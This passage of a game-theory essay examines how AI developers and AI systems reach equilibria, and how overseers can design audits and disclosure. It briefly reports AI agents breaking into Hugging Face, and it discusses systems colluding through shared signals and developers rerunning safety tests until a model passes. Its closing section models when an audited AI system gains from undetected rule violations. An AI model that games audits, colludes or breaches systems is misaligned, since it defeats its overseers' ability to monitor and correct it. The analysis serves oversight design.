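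Two competing developers do not have nested information, because each knows its own models best. They also see some of the same signals, such as published estimates of a rival's progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. If we treat such estimates as continuous, the developers are like Stinchcombe's competing firms, and neither Milgrom and Weber's theorem nor the theorem for nested information applies.

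Whether this matters depends on what the developers want. Suppose each chooses between pausing and continuing. If pausing is more attractive to each when the other pauses, the game is supermodular and has an equilibrium whatever the developers know. But suppose the leader wants to pause only if the laggard does, while the laggard wants to continue if the leader pauses, hoping to catch up, and to give up and pause if the leader continues. The leader then wants to match the laggard, and the laggard wants to do the opposite of the leader, as types with different first signs do in Hellman's game. For there to be no equilibrium, each developer's best choice would also have to depend on what the other would do in a slightly different situation, and so on without end.

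### Disclosing a secret only to those who have committed themselves

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, ask how well agents could cooperate if they could read one another's commitments and prove what they know. In their example, country 1 proposes how to divide a territory, and the two countries go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover which of two places is the weak point in country 2's defences. Country 1 would not attack without knowing this, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two countries go to war whenever the army is strong.

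An AI developer that lets evaluators examine its models has a similar problem, because rivals may learn how to build the models from evidence about their safety. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this as a reason for redacting much of METR's November assessment.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a commitment device that can respond to the other players' devices. The equilibrium device works as follows:

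1. If everyone else has submitted the same device, disclose your type to them and play the agreed actions.
2. If one player has submitted a different device, disclose your type to everyone except that player, and play a punishment.

The agreement must give each type of each player at least as much as that type could earn while being punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a feasible payoff can be achieved in equilibrium if and only if it meets this condition. The agreement doesn't have to give players a reason to report honestly, because they can withhold their type but cannot fake it.

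Each player can have any set of types, with a common prior over all combinations, and the players share a trusted random signal. The proof constructs the equilibrium directly, so it needs neither a fixed-point theorem nor absolute continuity of information. But it assumes that a suitable agreement exists. Any equilibrium of the original game provides one, since the other players can punish a deviator by playing their equilibrium strategies.

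A game without an equilibrium can still have a suitable agreement, as Hellman's game does. Once the players have disclosed their types, they know the state and therefore who is active. They can agree that the inactive player plays U and that the active player plays U if the first sign is +1 and D if it is −1. The active player then earns 1 at every state. If one player submits a different device, the other always plays D, so the deviator earns at most 0.7 when active. The agreement is therefore a measurable equilibrium.

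If every player discloses its whole type and the types together determine the state, each state is a common knowledge component by itself. The structure is then smooth, so an equilibrium exists by Hellman and Levy's theorem.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also implement the devices as computer programs and obtain interim ε-equilibria that correspond to the equilibria with abstract devices. They acknowledge that current systems lack the necessary transparency and power to commit, and present the model as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve.

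Real developers can also disclose selectively, which is harder to deal with than silence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and reports only some of the results. The sender's type is the largest number of extra experiments it can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this number, and the sender could gain from selective reporting, every equilibrium gives the sender less than it would get if it could commit to running no extra experiments.

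The model might apply to AI safety tests, though it is not specific to AI. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test with probability 0.2. A developer that can secretly repeat the test ten times will get at least one pass with probability 0.89. A reported pass therefore means little to someone who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. An evaluator inside the company could count the tests, which would help an honest developer as well as the public.

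### Finitely many types and fragile equilibria

A digital system has finitely many memory states, so it can have only finitely many types. If its outputs have limited length, it also has finitely many actions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a game among finitely many such systems always has an equilibrium. Strictly speaking, then, an equilibrium can fail to exist only in a model that replaces these finite sets of types or actions with a continuum.

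But the equilibrium of a finite game may be too fragile to use. In Hellman's game with 1000 levels, every type at level 1000 has to play U, and the earlier argument about nearly pure types applies from there down to level 1. In every interim ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/100, the product of the first 999 signs therefore determines the more likely action at level 1. O must read all 999 signs to play that action, and misreading just one reverses it. If O misreads each sign with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, O gets the product right only 57% of the time.

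The ex ante standard is much easier to meet, because the profile that cuts the game off at level 10 meets it here too. Both kinds of approximate equilibrium exist in the finite game, but they still differ greatly.

Two systems with limited computing power would also have to stop reasoning at the same depth, or their plans would agree only half the time, as solutions on different grids do. A finite model guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that independently built systems will find the same one.

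Systems can fail to settle even in very small games. Suppose two systems each choose Left or Right. The first wants to match the second's action, the second wants to avoid a match, and they take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current action. If both start at Left, the second switches to Right, the first follows, the second returns to Left, and the first follows again. They repeat these four steps forever, although the game has an equilibrium in which each chooses by tossing a fair coin. Hammond and colleagues list cycles of this kind, along with feedback loops and chaos, under "destabilising dynamics". These dynamics seem a more realistic concern than a missing equilibrium, since they can arise without a continuum of types or an unusual information structure.

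Shared signals are especially common among AI systems because software is easy to copy. If two copies of a model read only the same document, their information is identical and therefore nested. If each also has a private conversation with its own user, their information is no longer nested, and if signals are continuous, it is not absolutely continuous either. Copies may also make the same mistakes, which Hammond and colleagues list as a separate risk.

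Overseers can share mistakes in the same way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026, outside researchers investigated the breach. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. If several evaluators relied on the same analysis model, their reports would be less independent than they look.

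Testing AI systems one at a time cannot show how they respond to one another, but the results of testing them together are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing a system of several agents instead of a single model adds sources of variance to the result.

### Agents that learn about one another

Systems that interact repeatedly might reach an equilibrium by learning. The best-known result of this kind is a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer (1993). Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, restates it and answers a question it left open.

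In the theorem, finitely many players repeat a game with finitely many actions and discount future payoffs. Each has beliefs about the others' strategies and plays a best reply to those beliefs. Let P be the probability distribution over infinite sequences of play that the players' actual strategies produce, and let Qⱼ be the distribution that player j expects. The theorem again assumes absolute continuity, this time of P with respect to each Qⱼ, meaning that every event with probability zero under Qⱼ also has probability zero under P.

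A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they satisfy a slightly stronger condition:

Qⱼ = λP + (1 − λ)P′, for some λ between 0 and 1 and some distribution P′.

In words, player j gives at least some weight to what will actually happen. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under this condition, for every ε > 0, there is with probability one a time after which future play always resembles that of some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. The players may rotate among several such equilibria.

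The assumption is hard to satisfy because each player's best replies must be among the strategies that the others consider possible. Suppose the two systems, one wanting to match and the other to avoid a match, play many rounds, and each believes that the other plays Left with some fixed but unknown probability. If each starts with a uniform prior over this probability, past play determines whether its best reply in each round is Left or Right, with a fixed rule to settle ties. Actual play therefore follows one definite sequence. But each system's beliefs give every particular infinite sequence probability zero, so they contain no grain of truth. Widening their beliefs to include such sequences also changes their best replies, which may again fall outside what the other expects. Levy cites Miller and Sanchirico, who criticise the assumption as demanding too much coordination and as holding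 only in exceptional cases.

This problem does not arise in Bayesian games with finitely many types if the players already follow a Bayesian equilibrium. Each player then knows how every type of the others would play and gives their true types a positive probability, which can serve as λ. By the theorem, the players eventually behave almost as if they knew one another's payoffs, even if they never learn them. With a continuum of types, the true types usually have probability zero, so this argument no longer works.

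Kalai and Lehrer asked whether play must also come to resemble an exact equilibrium. Levy shows that it need not, using a game with six players and two actions. The idea is that a tiny error in beliefs can cause a much larger change in behaviour. Four of the players, A₁ to A₄, receive 0 for playing R. In certain rounds, L pays each of them

c − (the product of the other three's probabilities of playing L, each minus 1/2),

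where c is the probability that another player, C, plays L. In these rounds C actually plays R, so c is 0, but the four believe that c is a small number δ³. They are then indifferent if each plays L with probability 1/2 + δ, because the product is also δ³. With δ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 in their beliefs moves their behaviour by 0.1. Yet if they knew that c is 0, all four could not play L more than half the time in an equilibrium of the single round, because L would then pay less than R.

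Levy lets δ shrink from one such round to the next, for example in proportion to 1/√n in the nth. The errors in beliefs have a finite sum, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth, but the squared deviations in behaviour have an infinite sum. Between these rounds everyone plays L for long stretches, so future rewards hardly affect what the players do in the rounds themselves. Levy proves that actual play stays as far as possible from every exact equilibrium of the repeated game, in the sense that for each one, some event has probability one under actual play and probability zero under the equilibrium. A second version gives the same result for a Bayesian game with finitely many types.

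Exact equilibrium does fail here in a game with finitely many types, but I don't expect this to matter much to designers. In each of these rounds, the four lose at most about δ³ by acting on their mistaken beliefs. With δ proportional to 1/√n, the sum of δ² grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so an observer would need a very long time to notice the difference. Levy calls the payoffs "highly non-generic" and leaves open whether the same can happen in typical games or with two players. Kalai and Lehrer's approximate result still holds, but only for players whose beliefs satisfy its assumption.

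*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers how players who meet only once, and so cannot learn from repetition, might come to trust each other to play their parts in an equilibrium. If they can discuss their plans until they understand one another, they have already given up some privacy, and they might often be able to reveal their inner workings and make conditional commitments instead. The equilibria of the original game may then be the wrong ones to look for if the players are transparent AI systems. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different systems' commitments may be incompatible.

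### Consequences for design

The existence theorems suggest several ways to make an arrangement more stable, each with a drawback. Those given below without a source are inferences from the mathematics.

Designers can add independent noise to signals that several systems share. This restores absolute continuity in a model with continuous signals, and in a real digital system it stops the players from basing their actions on ever finer details, including details they might use to collude. Each system needs its own noise because a common error would be another shared signal. The noise also makes each system's information less accurate. If a risk score is uniform between 0 and 1 and triggers an alarm above 0.5, an error spread evenly up to 0.1 in either direction puts 5% of cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

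A coarse report, such as "low", "medium" or "high" risk, reduces the number of types and makes an equilibrium easier to compute. This works only if the players don't see the underlying data, because otherwise their types would be as fine as before. Readers also lose the means to check a coarse report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check.

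Nested access would guarantee an exact equilibrium even with continuous signals. Jacobovic and colleagues point out that information becomes nested when it passes down a strict hierarchy in which each member tells only the one directly below, no matter what they choose to say. But if the developer is at the top, it decides what its overseers learn. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR has instead proposed private staff interviews, according to Reuters. Such interviews would break the nesting, but they may reveal problems that the developer's management has missed or would rather hide. I think overseers should accept the loss of nesting, because real systems have finitely many types and don't need it to have an equilibrium.

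Putting the overseer at the top instead requires it to see everything the developer sees, including trade secrets. It also does little when several developers compete, because a fully informed overseer doesn't change what the developers know about one another, and the extension of the nested theorem to trees requires that the developers not affect one another's payoffs directly.

A mediator could coordinate systems that cannot find a common equilibrium by themselves, though in games like Hellman's it needs some of their private information. Everyone must then trust the mediator, and a mistaken or compromised one could mislead all the systems at once. Conditional disclosure among the systems avoids this single point of failure but requires them to verify one another's commitments.

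If AI agents bid for something scarce, such as computing time, the rules should settle ties explicitly. For two agents, the separate grids described earlier would be enough. One agent would bid only even numbers of cents and the other only odd numbers. This rule is arbitrary, and someone has to enforce it.

Designers can accept an approximate equilibrium, but they should then say whether the guarantee is ex ante (averaged over types) or interim (for each type). Suppose an overseer audits a fraction p of an AI system's actions and always detects a violation that it audits. The system gains g from an undetected violation and loses f from a detected one, so its expected gain from violating is (1 − p)g − pf. Let f = 9 and p = 0.1, and suppose 99% of types have g = 1 and 1% have g = 9. The types with g = 1 expect to gain nothing from violating, while those with g = 9 expect to gain 7.2. The average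 over all types is only 0.072, so an ex ante guarantee would make the arrangement look safe. The interim standard is better here because an overseer worries about the rare type with a strong reason to misbehave.

The overseer can do better still by setting p to at least g/(g + f) for the largest plausible g. No type then gains by violating the rules, whatever it believes about the other systems and whatever they do. This holds without an equilibrium among the systems, a common prior or any condition on their information. In the example, the overseer would have to audit half of all actions instead of a tenth. It must also commit to that rate, because once nobody violates, it can save money by auditing less.
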